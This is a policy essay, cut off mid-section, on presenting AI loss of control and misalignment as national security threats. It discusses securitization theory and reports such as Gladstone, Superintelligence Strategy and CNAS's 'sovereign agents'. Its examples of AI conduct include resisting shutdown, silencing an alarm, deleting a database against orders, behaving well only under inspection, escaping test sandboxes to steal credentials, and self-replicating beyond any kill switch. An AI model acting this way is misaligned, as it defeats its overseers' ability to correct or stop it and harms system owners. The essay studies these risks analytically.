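# Presenting AI loss of control and misalignment as national security threats

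## What loss of control means, and what it means to call it a security threat

Loss of control over artificial intelligence means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Some researchers, companies and campaigners present it to governments as a threat to national security. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a policy paper, covers it in the same chapter as terrorism and rivalry between states. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of how well the US government could detect and respond to AI-related threats, says that the abilities that make a model valuable could also endanger national security "if misused or uncontrolled". Those who use this security frame hope that governments will respond with the money, laws and staff they find for other security problems. But security institutions mostly deal with enemies, and people can lose control of an AI system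 without any enemy being involved.

### Misuse, malfunction and misalignment

Suppose a city loses its electricity for two days. Perhaps a hostile state used an AI model to find a way into the grid operator's network and then opened the breakers. This is misuse, or weaponisation, in which a person, group or state deliberately uses an AI system to do harm. Or perhaps the operator runs the grid with an AI system, and a software update garbled the readings from some sensors, so the system cut off customers it should have kept supplied. This is a fault of a kind engineers have dealt with for as long as grids have had computers.

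Now suppose the network is secure and the software runs as written. The operator trained the system to hold down the cost of reserve power, and a district with no electricity needs no reserves, so the system cuts the district off. An alarm would bring engineers to restore the power, so the system silences the alarm too. This is misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues goals or behaves in ways its developers and operators did not intend. The blackout is just as severe, but there is no state to deter, no intruder to lock out, and no faulty line of code to find.

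Misalignment and loss of control overlap but are not the same. If the engineers notice the dark district and switch the system off within ten minutes, the system was misaligned but they kept control of it. The garbled sensor readings could lead to loss of control if the faulty system also locked the engineers out.

### How much control has to be lost

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues tried to define loss of control in Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025). Apollo tests AI models for deception and the pursuit of misaligned goals. Its researchers found that policymakers on both sides of the Atlantic were writing the term into laws and codes without a shared understanding of what it meant.

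Two of the most widely negotiated definitions of loss of control differ on whether control must be hard to regain. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment, requires that systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". In one recent case, a coding assistant wiped a company's production database after its user told it to change nothing. That was loss of control on a literal reading of the European wording, but plainly not under the report's definition, because regaining control was simple. Other definitions differ even more. The Gladstone Action Plan of 2024 described a system that escapes all human efforts to contain its impact, while a US Senate bill of 2025 included one that merely operates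 beyond its intended scope.

Stix and colleagues trace the confusion to several disagreements. Some writers think only a system more intelligent than humans could escape control, while others think any sufficiently capable system could. Some write about control and others about oversight, and they differ on whether people could regain control. The term is also new, and most of the literature the researchers read did not use it. Older industries did not help settle its meaning, because they use it for other things. In defence documents, "loss of control" can mean that an adversary has gained control of a nuclear weapon or that somebody has lost classified information. In nuclear regulation, it can mean that a radioactive source is missing. An official used to those meanings may not understand the term to mean that a model has goals of its own.

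The researchers worried that vague definitions would cause false alarms over small failures and hide the early signs of large ones, so they turned to scenarios instead. They read 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, and kept the 12 whose outcomes were concrete enough to estimate in dollars. They rated each for severity (how many people it harms, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), and arrived at three degrees of loss of control.

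| Degree | Harm | Containment | Concrete scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Below about $1.4 billion | Easy, at little or no cost | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Above that line, short of existential catastrophe | Difficult and perhaps very costly, but possible | 8 |
| Strict loss of control | Total and permanent, such as human extinction | Impossible | 4 |

The lower boundary comes from a 2011 US government homeland security risk assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused losses of $1 billion or more, or about $1.4 billion after inflation. The researchers placed every scenario on a logarithmic scale, 100 × log₁₀(dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴), so that $1 scores 0 and $550 trillion, their figure for extinction, scores 100. The threshold scores 62. Even the smallest scenario, at $30 billion, is about twenty times the threshold in dollars.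 The researchers infer from this that writers on loss of control do not mean events like the wiped database, though they allow that such deviations may be early warnings of something worse.

Twelve passages are weak evidence for that inference. The researchers also used the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence, so the two axes of their graph show the same thing, and they concede that extinction is unusually easy to price. The borrowed threshold is still useful because it gives officials a familiar way to say when an AI failure becomes a national matter. But it measures damage, so a two-billion-dollar blackout crosses it whether hackers or an unintended goal caused the blackout. Apollo Research treats cause separately, naming two possible triggers of loss of control, misalignment and "pure malfunctions", and expects malfunctions to remain possible even if someone solves alignment.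 A government could therefore take loss of control seriously while spending all its money for the problem on malfunctions and none on misalignment.

### Security as something people do with words

*Security* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, is the founding text of securitization theory and gives the standard account of how an issue becomes a security issue. They were less interested in whether a danger is objectively grave than in how people come to treat it as a matter of survival. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) gives the example of terrorism, which kills far fewer people each year than traffic accidents do, but which governments have used to justify mass surveillance and wars.

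The theory borrows from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who pointed out that some sentences perform an action. Saying "I promise," for example, makes a promise. Wæver's *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995) argues that "security" works the same way, because a state representative who says it "claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary" against the development in question.

In the 1998 version of securitization theory, a speaker declares that something of value, the "referent object", faces an existential threat. If an audience accepts the claim, the speaker gains permission to take exceptional measures outside the normal rules of politics. The declaration alone is a "securitizing move", and Baele and Thomson, in *Securitization Theory*, a textbook chapter, stress that such moves can fail. A move's success depends largely on the setting and the speaker's standing.

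In the 1998 book, the speaker can be a lobbyist or pressure group as well as a political leader, so AI scientists and campaigning organisations qualify as speakers on loss of control. Wæver's earlier chapter was stricter, holding that "something is a security problem when the elites declare it to be so." On that view, a worried researcher can only persuade an official to make the declaration. The audience that matters is then a fairly small group of ministers, legislators, and defence and intelligence officials.

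Exceptional measures are harder to identify. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, examined 25 American texts by government bodies, technical experts and the press. They point out that requiring developers to report their training processes and test results is ordinary regulation, like the rules for drug makers and airlines. A regime in which government registers, monitors and controls every AI system above some level of capability would probably need securitization first. By that standard, a research grant for work on misalignment is not exceptional. Advocates who ask a defence agency for one are using a security frame, because they want a security institution to deal with the problem. But they are not asking anyone to suspend the rules, and most of the theory's warnings are about requests to do that.

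### No enemy, and more than one nation

That leaves the threat itself and the thing under threat, and loss of control fits the theory badly on both.

Wæver describes security as historically the field in which states threaten one another and try to impose their will. He argued that even when people extend the word to economics or the environment, they keep the pattern of a war, with challenge, resistance, escalation, and victory or defeat. The grid system that silenced its alarm doesn't fit this pattern, because it was not challenging anybody. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells distinguish between threat language and risk language in discussions of security. Threat language involves a clear antagonist, urgency and exceptional measures. Risk language deals with diffuse future harms, often with no defined opponent, and leads to precaution and continuous management. Misalignment fits naturally into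 risk language.

Bodies that specialise in security tend to discuss AI more in terms of militarization than regulation. A report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the US president and Congress, refers to China 696 times. Of the passages researchers coded in it, 10.67% concerned militarization and 3.34% regulation. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, 1.60% concerned militarization and 20.32% regulation. The comparison shows how a security commission is used to describing AI, but the two documents serve different purposes, so it cannot show how either institution would have handled a misaligned model.

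Governments can treat something as a national security threat even when there is no enemy behind it, as they have with epidemics. Baele and Thomson recall that Barack Obama made Ebola a national security priority in 2014 and set up a military command centre in Liberia. In 2020 Donald Trump declared the United States at war with "an invisible enemy", and other leaders said much the same of Covid-19. Governments can evidently mobilise against something that has no intentions if they talk about it as though it had some. Unlike a virus, however, an AI system has a developer, investors and customers, sometimes including the government it might endanger. Measures against it would fall on companies which that government may also count as strategic assets.

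The threatened object is also awkward, because scientists who warn of extinction usually speak for humanity. The best-known example is a one-sentence statement published in 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Sears (2020), in *Existential Security*, proposed a framework for security policy centred on humanity's survival. Yet Wæver had insisted that "the concept of security refers to the state", and in a 2003 definition by Buzan and Wæver, quoted in Stritzel (2007), the shared sense of threat arises "within a political community". Humanity is not a political community that can vote on budgets. Buzan and Wæver (2009) returned to the problem of scale in *Macrosecuritization and Security Constellations*. Their school had held that states easily construct each other as threats, while a speaker for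 something as large as the international system struggles to find an audience.

An advocate can answer that every nation is part of humanity. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells list loss of control among the dangers that inherently affect individual states, and they argue that a state protecting itself may unintentionally protect others. They cite biological weapons as a precedent, because states first gave up their programmes for national security reasons and only later negotiated a convention. Stix and colleagues add that events in one country could set off a strict loss of control that affects every country, which gives each government a selfish interest in what the others build.

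This is a fair answer about the interest, but it does not settle the remedy. A government that fears a rival's runaway system might seek a shared limit on AI development, or it might try to build advanced AI first.

### Why security measures might last

The expectation that security measures outlast others is a hypothesis. The reasoning is that defence ministries and intelligence agencies keep most of their budgets when governments change, that parties that fight over regulating companies agree more readily about national defence, and that a minister who closes a security programme risks the blame for whatever happens next. Securitization theory makes this somewhat plausible, because securitization is supposed to lift an issue above ordinary political bargaining. Research on epidemics also suggests that security language can raise a disease on the agenda and release money, but that doesn't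 mean the funding will last. Baele and Thomson report that opponents of securitizing climate change object that security measures tend to be short-term. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells expect steady risk management to prove more sustainable than threat language. They also found that the threat-based government texts came mostly from the first Trump administration and the risk-based ones more often from Biden's, a pattern they call inconclusive. If the pattern holds, the frame itself may change with the government, which its users hope to avoid.

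### Uptake, fidelity and durability

Securitization succeeds when an audience accepts that a threat exists. The theory is less helpful when the audience accepts a different threat from the one the speaker described, which is the more likely failure with misalignment. Three tests can distinguish these outcomes.

Uptake means that misalignment has entered an official text, budget or institution at all. Statutes, appropriations, published strategies and agencies' stated remits count. Testimony by an outside witness does not, because the witness raised the subject, and neither does a legislator's question, which shows little more than attention. The word "misalignment" need not appear if the text describes systems that pursue unintended goals or resist correction. The phrase "loss of control" on its own counts only provisionally, because it can mean many other things.

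Fidelity is whether what enters still concerns AI with unintended goals, and not only misuse, hacking or unreliable products. One way to check is to suppose that there is no attacker and the software runs as written, then see whether the text still requires anyone to do anything. Rules requiring grid operators to keep intruders out or test for faulty sensors fail this check. A rule requiring them to find out whether the system would silence an alarm to protect its savings passes, even if other clauses of the same law deal with hackers.

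A measure is durable if it survives a change of government, minister or institutional name. This can be judged only after such a change, so the durability of a programme still under the government that created it is unknown. The institution must also continue the same work. A renamed institute that still studies unintended goals counts as durable, but an institute that keeps its name, staff and building and switches to cybercrime does not.

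## The case for presenting loss of control as a security threat

People who want governments to treat loss of control as a security threat argue that it could do as much harm as a war, and that only states can force developers and officials to prepare for it. They also argue that some people in power who ignore arguments about AI safety will listen to arguments about national security.

These claims predate ChatGPT. In 2018 Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, wrote *Technology Roulette* for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In its summary, CNAS (2018) warns that AI systems, pathogens and computer viruses that others release by accident "could become as much our problem as theirs". Danzig made his case to the national security community, calling for agreed reporting systems, common contingency plans and treaties. The danger he described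 was a security matter even without an enemy, because an accident in one country could harm another.

### The argument at its strongest

Governments spend heavily on preparing for wars they do not expect to fight. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction is an expected loss of $550 billion, based on Apollo Research's monetary valuation of extinction. That figure depends on the probability, and a House of Lords Library briefing says that both the likelihood of loss of control and the harm it would do are uncertain. But governments also maintain early-warning radars without knowing the probability of a nuclear war.

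Advocates also have to explain what a state can do about loss of control that companies and scientists cannot, because the scale of a threat is not enough to make it a job for security institutions. A bad pandemic, for example, can kill more people than a war, but most countries leave pandemics mainly to their health ministries.

*Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) argues that competition pushes frontier AI companies to put capabilities ahead of safety, even though their executives have publicly acknowledged the dangers. Suppose a developer thinks its next model needs six more months of testing. If it waits and its rivals do not, it loses customers, and an equally risky model reaches the market anyway. Every developer might prefer that they all wait, but none wants to go first, whereas a government can require them all to wait at the same time.

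Aviation regulators also bind rival companies, without anyone having to call plane crashes a threat to the nation. Advocates reply that a similar AI regulator could not regulate a developer in another country and might not know what that developer was building. An intelligence agency might find out, and export controls can keep the developer from getting advanced chips. Harris and colleagues add that AI moves so fast that events could overtake "an ordinary policymaking process". This is a reasonable case for involving security agencies in the foreign part of the problem, but a weaker one for giving them the domestic part, where a regulator with the power to inspect and forbid could do the same job.

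The remaining claim is that a legislator who distrusts regulation of technology companies may still sit on an armed services committee and take a threat briefing seriously. The evidence is mostly that people in security roles have been willing to listen. The US State Department paid for a study of the danger, a Senate defence subcommittee heard about the danger, and the head of a British intelligence agency included it in his annual threat speech. Mark Beall, who co-wrote the State Department study, later testified to Congress. These examples show that officials and legislators will listen to the security argument, but not that a plain safety argument would have failed with the same people, or that they did anything afterwards.

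### What the State Department paid for

*Defense in Depth* is better known as the Gladstone report, after Gladstone AI, the small company that wrote it. The State Department commissioned it in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Billy Perrigo, who first reported on the document in *Time* in March 2024, wrote that the federal contract was worth $250,000. Gladstone's founders, the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, briefed government staff on AI, and Beall had worked on AI policy at the Pentagon.

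Over thirteen months of work, the writers talked to more than 200 people, including officials in the American, British and Canadian governments, staff of the large cloud companies and of AI safety organisations, and security and computing experts. They also had what they call "formal and informal contacts" inside the AI companies. The finished plan is dated 26 February 2024.

Harris and colleagues give equal weight to two dangers. In weaponisation, someone steals a powerful model from its American developer and uses it against the United States. In loss of control, the developer can no longer control its own system. They describe these as risks like those of weapons of mass destruction, and they argue that the spread of AI capabilities makes both worse. This lets them offer one plan for two rather different problems. Securing a model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which anyone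 needs to run the model) helps prevent theft and limits how many developers can lose control of a powerful model. But it does not change the model's goals.

### From training methods to a system nobody can stop

A footnote in the plan's executive summary defines loss of control as the result of an "AGI alignment failure". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means a system that outperforms humans in every economically and strategically relevant domain. The reasoning behind the footnote comes largely from research the plan cites.

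Developers set up a training process that scores a model's outputs and adjusts billions of internal numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely, rather than writing goals into the model directly. This process also reinforces behaviour that only looks right to the person or program doing the scoring. A developer can therefore unknowingly train a model to do something they did not intend, much as the power grid operator who rewarded low costs got a system that cut off a district.

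That explains how a model could have unintended goals, but not why it would resist anybody. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, a 2019 paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues, addresses this step. A small example shows the core of the result. Suppose an agent can either let people switch it off, which leads to one final outcome, or stay on and choose among *n* others. If each outcome's value is drawn at random from the same distribution, each of the *n* + 1 outcomes is equally likely to be the best, so staying on is the better choice with probability *n*/(*n* + 1). That is 75% if staying on makes three outcomes available, and 99% if it makes 99 available. The agent does not need to care about survival, because for most goals being switched off rules out the best outcome.

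Developers usually correct a model by having people judge its answers and training it on those judgements. In the 2023 announcement that the plan cites, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who then led OpenAI's work on the problem, said that people would not be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. If a model can also detect when somebody is checking it, it has a reason to behave well during the check. Its developers then see good results and deploy it. The last step in the argument is that a sufficiently capable system, once deployed, can defeat attempts to shut it down.

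Some steps in this argument are stronger than others. People who build these systems commonly see training reinforce the wrong thing. Turner's theorem is sound, but it applies to perfectly optimal agents with randomly drawn goals, and real training produces neither. It shows why resisting shutdown would be useful for many goals, but not how often training produces a model that resists for that reason. The final step depends on how capable systems become and how quickly. Harris and colleagues note that all the frontier companies had said they intended or expected to reach AGI by the end of the decade, though a company seeking investors has reasons to say so whether or not it is true.

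### Safeguards, licences and treaties

The plan has five lines of effort, which begin with quick executive action and end with international law.

| Line of effort | Main proposals | What it would do about unintended goals |
|---|---|---|
| Interim safeguards, within one to three years | An AI observatory, temporary duties for developers, a task force to oversee them, controls on the AI supply chain | Depends on what the duties require |
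| Preparedness | Working groups, training for officials, warning signs for AI incidents, contingency plans | Prepares officials for incidents, including those involving AGI |
| Research and standards | Public money for safety research, including alignment methods meant to work for AGI | Addresses them directly |
| Law, for four years and beyond | A licensing agency, civil and criminal liability, emergency powers | Could refuse a licence, and would attach liability to accidents as well as weaponisation |
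| International rules | Safeguards in treaties, an International AI Agency to verify them, joint supply controls with allies | Would extend the domestic rules to other states |

The proposed agency, the Frontier AI Systems Administration, would write rules and issue licences for developing and deploying advanced AI. According to Perrigo, the plan also recommended that Congress outlaw training models with more than a certain amount of computing power. The agency would set the limit, and the plan's example was a level just above that used to train the most advanced models of the time, such as GPT-4. Perrigo also reported that the plan urged authorities to consider banning the open publication of powerful models' weights, with prison as a possible penalty.

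Harris and colleagues tie these limits together with a quantity they call the AI breakout timeline. The term comes from nuclear policy, where breakout time is how long a country would need to produce enough material for a bomb. For AI it is how long an actor would need to train a system from scratch that equals the current best. In the simplest case, if training takes *C* operations and the actor has *N* chips that each perform *r* useful operations per second, the timeline is

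*T* = *C* / (*N* × *r*).

Export controls on chips lengthen *T* by reducing *N*, or by reducing *r* if the actor can get only slower chips. Better algorithms shorten *T* by reducing *C*, and export controls on chips can't prevent that. The plan's example regime aims for a timeline of 18 months for a model equivalent to GPT-4 under worst-case assumptions. As algorithms improve, regulators would have to keep tightening the controls to keep the timeline at 18 months.

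The breakout timeline works well against someone trying to catch up in secret, but less well against misalignment. A licensed company at the frontier has a breakout time of zero because it already owns the best model, and it is also the company most likely to be the first to build a system it cannot control. For that company, the plan relies on licence conditions and alignment research. Alignment research is the part of the plan that most plainly passes the fidelity check.

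### Disclaimer, hype and the worth of 200 interviews

According to its first page, the contents of the Gladstone report "are the responsibility of the authors" and do not reflect the views of the State Department or the US government, though press coverage often described the report as the government's own. Paying for a study shows that a ministry is interested in the subject but does not mean it has adopted the conclusions, so the commission does not count as uptake.

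Even security specialists were cool towards the proposed ban on large training runs. Gregory Allen, who then directed the AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, told *Time* that he expected the US government to demand more transparency about the largest models rather than outlaw training them. He thought only an outside shock would change that.

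Other critics called the report hype. It is open to that charge in places, because it compares AI with weapons of mass destruction and proposes measures it calls "unprecedented". It also acknowledges that the timescale and degree of the risk are "highly uncertain" and that some of its recommendations may be flawed, but these caveats got much less attention than the word "extinction".

A more serious doubt is that the 200 people interviewed were not a random sample, and those who agree to discuss catastrophe with a company that studies it may be more worried than their colleagues. Anonymous employees of AI companies can give valuable testimony about poor security that outsiders would not see, but they have no such inside knowledge of whether a future system will escape. CNN reported in March 2024 that some of them had put the chance of an AI incident with global and irreversible effects during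 2024 at between 4% and 20%, and that the report itself described the estimates as informal and probably biased. No such incident occurred that year, but this is weak evidence against the estimates, because even the most worried of them had given an 80% chance of that outcome. Estimates that a year of evidence can barely test are a poor basis for a licensing regime, though they may be reason enough to start collecting better ones.

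Very little of the plan can be shown to have become policy. Congress has not created the Frontier AI Systems Administration, and there is no International AI Agency. The US government has done things that resemble some of the other proposals, but often before the plan was delivered. It began restricting exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, the same month it commissioned the study. In October 2023, four months before Gladstone delivered the plan, President Biden's executive order told developers to report very large training runs. Resemblance alone is weak evidence that the plan influenced later measures, because many people were asking for the same things.

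The plan asked for a system of "indications and warnings" for AI incidents. Two years later, *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) proposed one for loss of control. The paper was written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit that works on emerging security problems. The proposals are similar because both are based on a method the intelligence community has used for decades. Analysts pick an event they fear, work out what would have to happen first, and watch for the signs. An army about to invade, for example, cancels leave and moves blood supplies towards the border. The equivalent signs for AI might be a model copying its own weights or switching off a log. The method is harder to apply to AI because analysts know what invasions look like from many past cases, but nobody has yet seen an AI system put itself permanently beyond control.

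### Making one country's accident another country's business

Under the Gladstone plan, the American government would act against a danger from American companies. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published in March 2025, presents the danger as something a rival state might do, which is more familiar to security officials. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement on extinction. Schmidt had run Google and chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplied the Pentagon.

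They argue that "a national security lens" is the most effective way to deal with AI. Their discussion of loss of control covers the slow erosion of human control, AI agents that somebody lets loose, and what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. The recursion worries them because people would have to steer many quickly changing systems while safety methods were still catching up.

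Hendrycks and colleagues' central proposal is deterrence. A state that starts a crash programme to build superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work, could lose control of it, which "jeopardizes the security of all states", or keep control and gain a power that threatens every rival's survival. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the programme in either case, and could try by sabotaging the training run with a covert cyberattack or, at the extreme, by bombing the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues call this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and they think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. To keep it stable, they suggest that states spell out in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let others see enough of what goes on inside them.

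This is a clever answer to the problem that misalignment has no enemy. It treats the government whose recklessness might cause the accident as the enemy. One government can perhaps deter another from running a project in which a malfunction might occur, even though nobody can deter the malfunction itself. The idea also gives a purely selfish state a reason to care about alignment abroad.

The deterrence argument, however, barely depends on misalignment. The rival would sabotage the programme even if it were certain that the new system would obey its makers perfectly, because an obedient superintelligence in an enemy's hands is alarming enough. A defence ministry could therefore adopt the whole theory, including the cyber units and the escalation ladders, without funding any research into why models acquire goals that nobody gave them.

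Unlike a missile launch, which a state can see and answer, a model's goals are hard to see even for the people who trained it. A rival would therefore have to strike before knowing whether the system was dangerous. States would presumably base their red lines on a project's size or speed, which they can observe, and would then be threatening large projects in general, including the careful ones.

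*Superintelligence Strategy* relies on more than deterrence to prevent loss of control. It distinguishes "tame" technical problems, which have clear criteria for success, from "wicked" ones that change as people work on them. Getting today's models to follow instructions is a tame problem. The wicked problems include steering systems during an intelligence recursion and testing models for dangers that nobody has thought of yet. This work directly concerns unintended goals, but the paper also advises building AI-enabled weapons, carefully integrating AI into military command, and keeping "the broader Western world" in the lead. Critics who think the security frame encourages racing and secrecy can find examples in the paper.

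### An intelligence chief and a Senate subcommittee

In the same month, Jim Mitre of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation with long ties to the US military, took a similar message to the cybersecurity subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) first imagined a company announcing a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of human programmers, and asked how the US government would respond. The five problems are sudden wonder weapons, shifts in the balance of power, amateurs who can make weapons of mass destruction, artificial entities that act on their own, and international instability. Loss of control is the extreme case of the fourth problem.

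The list shows how the security frame can draw attention to misalignment, but also how many other problems compete for that attention. A senator who came to hear about Chinese military power also heard about machines that might resist being switched off, but could choose to work on the other four problems instead. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a workshop report from Canada's Centre for International Governance Innovation, is similarly broad. It recommends that governments prepare for the security implications of a full range of futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years.

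Ken McCallum, the director general of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, was more specific in his annual speech on threats to the country on 16 October 2025, when he raised "autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control". Insurance Journal (2025) reported that he also talked about terrorists using AI for propaganda and scouting targets, and states using it to manipulate elections and sharpen cyberattacks. He presented the autonomous systems as a separate matter, a "next frontier" that MI5 had to examine while it dealt with those present threats.

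The Independent quotes him as saying that he was not "forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios", but that it would be "reckless" to ignore the potential for harm. He also remarked that artificial intelligence might never "mean" people harm. A security chief was telling an audience used to spies and bombers that a threat could lack intent and still be his service's business. That matters more here than the warning, because sceptics of the security frame doubt that such institutions can say this.

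On Wæver's stricter account of securitization, in which elites declare what counts as a security threat, McCallum is far better placed to do so than any researcher. He could also speak for an agency with its own staff and budget, and MI5 had begun work on the risk, according to The Independent. His speech shows that the idea reached the top of a security service with its meaning intact, but he announced no programme, funding or legal duty, so it remains unclear what the service will do about it.

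### Agents that nobody can switch off

The newest version of the argument came after AI agents (models that carry out computer tasks on their own) broke out of test environments in the summer of 2026 and reached real systems. One of these incidents involved agents from OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face. In *Out of Bounds*, a CSIS commentary, Mehta (2026) took it as evidence of deep flaws in both the AI companies' cybersecurity and the government's oversight of them.

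CNAS published *Sovereign Agents: The Pathway to Irreversible Loss of Control*, by Ben Hayum, Janet Egan and Caleb Withers, in the autumn of 2026. *Guilty On Two Counts* (Hermes, 2026), a humorous blog post written by an AI system, summarizes it in fair detail. The CNAS report distinguishes two kinds of agent that operate outside human control. A persistent agent still has a fixed goal it could complete, such as winning a hacking exercise, while a sovereign agent pursues its own survival, which has no end point. Euronews' *Beyond rogue AI, new 'sovereign agents' could evade every kill switch* (2026) described this as the difference between agents that go rogue on a task and "agents that never stop".

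Seven capabilities define how sovereign an agent is. To qualify, it must be able to change its own directives and keep itself hosted, which means securing the computers it runs on and access to its own model. It becomes what CNAS calls an expanded case if it also has more money and computing power, copies on many machines, coordination among those copies, resistance to shutdown and the ability to improve itself. The report describes the result as "proliferation with no kill switch". Such an agent might pay for servers in several countries with money it earned online, so an official who persuaded one hosting company to shut it down would remove only one copy.

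This improves on the argument by Harris and colleagues at Gladstone, which depends on a system so capable that it could defeat all human efforts to contain it. A sovereign agent only has to be too hard for people to remove in practice, as some ordinary computer worms have been without any intelligence. Evaluators can also test for the seven capabilities one at a time, so a government could act without first settling the debate about superintelligence.

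The evidence does not establish the conclusion, however. According to Hermes, the report says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had each disclosed that agents escaped containment during cybersecurity tests and attacked real systems, and that the British AI Security Institute had reported comparable attacks. The agents in the Hugging Face case stole passwords and access keys. All of these agents had limited goals, so they were persistent agents at most. The statement "If sovereign agents are not already possible, they will be soon" is a rather open-ended forecast.

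The incidents do support the narrower point that agents can cause trouble on other people's computers without anyone ordering or intending it. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic (2026) judged that its own models had behaved in a misaligned way, because they discounted signs that their surroundings were real and recklessly continued the task.

The idea of a sovereign agent covers both misaligned systems and systems that do what they were told. A model trained to do office work that starts changing its own directives and renting servers is misaligned. If an enthusiast tells an agent to keep itself running no matter what and then releases it, people have lost control of it without any misalignment, because it is following its instructions. CNAS wants Congress to "hold those who release sovereign agents liable for the harms that follow", which would apply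 most easily to the enthusiast. It also wants AI companies to name sovereign agents in their safety frameworks and test for them. This would do more about the office model, because a company would have to look for the dangerous capabilities even if nobody intended to use them. The report also asks lawmakers to require transparency and incident reports, and asks developers to work with government agencies to build isolated test sites and kill switches.

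Detecting a loss of control may be the harder part, and a kill switch is of little use if nobody notices when it is needed. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the companies moved quickly to lock down their systems after the summer, but the ability to notice a loss of control had not kept up with what the models could do.

CNAS's model for the response is the Conficker Working Group, a coalition of companies and researchers formed in 2009 to contain the Conficker computer worm. The precedent is attractive because it shows that public bodies and competing firms can cooperate quickly against a threat that is already spreading. The group's main tactic was to beat the worm's operators to registering the internet addresses that infected machines would contact for instructions. This was possible because researchers had worked out the list of addresses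 in advance from the worm's code, which they could not do for an agent that can change its own directives.

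## The case that security institutions keep misuse and drop misalignment

Some sceptics of the security frame expect officials to accept warnings about loss of control, but to keep only the part about misuse and drop misalignment. A civil servant who receives such a warning has to pass it to an office with staff and a budget, and security ministries have offices for hackers, spies, weapons and hostile states. Those offices can take on misuse, but none of them covers a model with goals that nobody gave it, so the civil servant leaves that part out or rewrites it as something an office already does. Wæver thought people who use the word "security" bring the pattern of a war with it, which would also push the rewriting towards misuse.

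### One blackout, two threat assessments

Analysts commonly assess a threat by asking who might do harm, whether they want to, whether they are able to, and whether they will get the chance. A columnist in SecurityWeek, a trade publication, calls the last three the "threat triangle" of capability, opportunity and intent. The political scientist J. David Singer had put a similar idea as a formula in 1958:

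perceived threat = estimated capability × estimated intent.

Because the formula multiplies capability by intent, an analyst who enters zero for intent gets zero threat, however great the capability. The table compares two ways a city could lose power, using the same questions for each.

| | A hostile state attacks the grid | The grid's own AI system cuts off a district |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | A foreign intelligence service with a name and a history | A product the operator bought, perhaps from a company the government also relies on |
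| Intent | To cause a blackout for political ends | No wish to harm anyone, only a goal that training produced by accident |
| Capability | The hackers' skill, plus whatever an AI model adds | Whatever the system can do with the controls it has |
| Opportunity | The hackers have to get in first | The operator gave the system access |

Capability causes little trouble, because evaluators can test what a model is able to do. Opportunity is easy to identify in both cases, but the usual response is to keep the attacker out, and the grid system is already inside. Intent is the main difficulty. Analysts can study a state's speeches, budgets and troop movements, and its leaders may back down if the consequences are severe enough. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS, 2010) defines a deterrent in its risk lexicon as a measure that works by "instilling fear, doubt, or anxiety", none of which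 the grid system feels.

Analysts can assess a threat without settling the question of intent. *Assessing Threats to U.S. Vital Interests*, published by the conservative Heritage Foundation, acknowledges that intent is hard to judge and scores observed behaviour and capability instead. This approach would suit AI fairly well because nobody would have to decide whether a machine can intend anything, though it works less well for a model that behaves differently under inspection.

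Official definitions of a threat can also include dangers without intent. Training material from FEMA, the US emergency management agency, repeats the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) definition, which includes natural occurrences. The IADC Lexicon reproduces the same entry and adds that analysts consider an adversary's intent and capability when a hazard is intentional, but estimate other hazards differently. Elsewhere in the lexicon, however, DHS distinguishes a threat from an adversary by saying that a threat "possesses both intent and capability".

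DHS's categories are a bigger problem than its definitions. An "accidental hazard" comes from negligence, error or unintended failure, such as a chemical tank with no barrier around it. An "adaptive risk" comes from people who cause harm on purpose and can change their behaviour in response to precautions. A misaligned model is unintended, but it may also adapt to precautions. An analyst who classifies it as an accidental hazard won't expect it to silence an alarm, and one who classifies it as an adaptive risk will look for a person behind the harm.

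*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) offers an alternative threat assessment based on criminology. It divides the risk into misaligned motive, the capability to do harm, and the ability to evade monitoring. "Motive" means only an objective that diverges from what people intended, and the five kinds include self-preservation and sycophancy (seeking approval at the expense of the truth). An analyst can therefore score intent above zero without claiming that the model is malicious. The framework is a research proposal, which a security service would still have to adopt.

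### Protecting the agent from attackers

The most natural way for security institutions to reframe misalignment is as a cybersecurity problem. This replaces the worry that an AI agent might act against its owner with the worry that somebody might hijack the agent.

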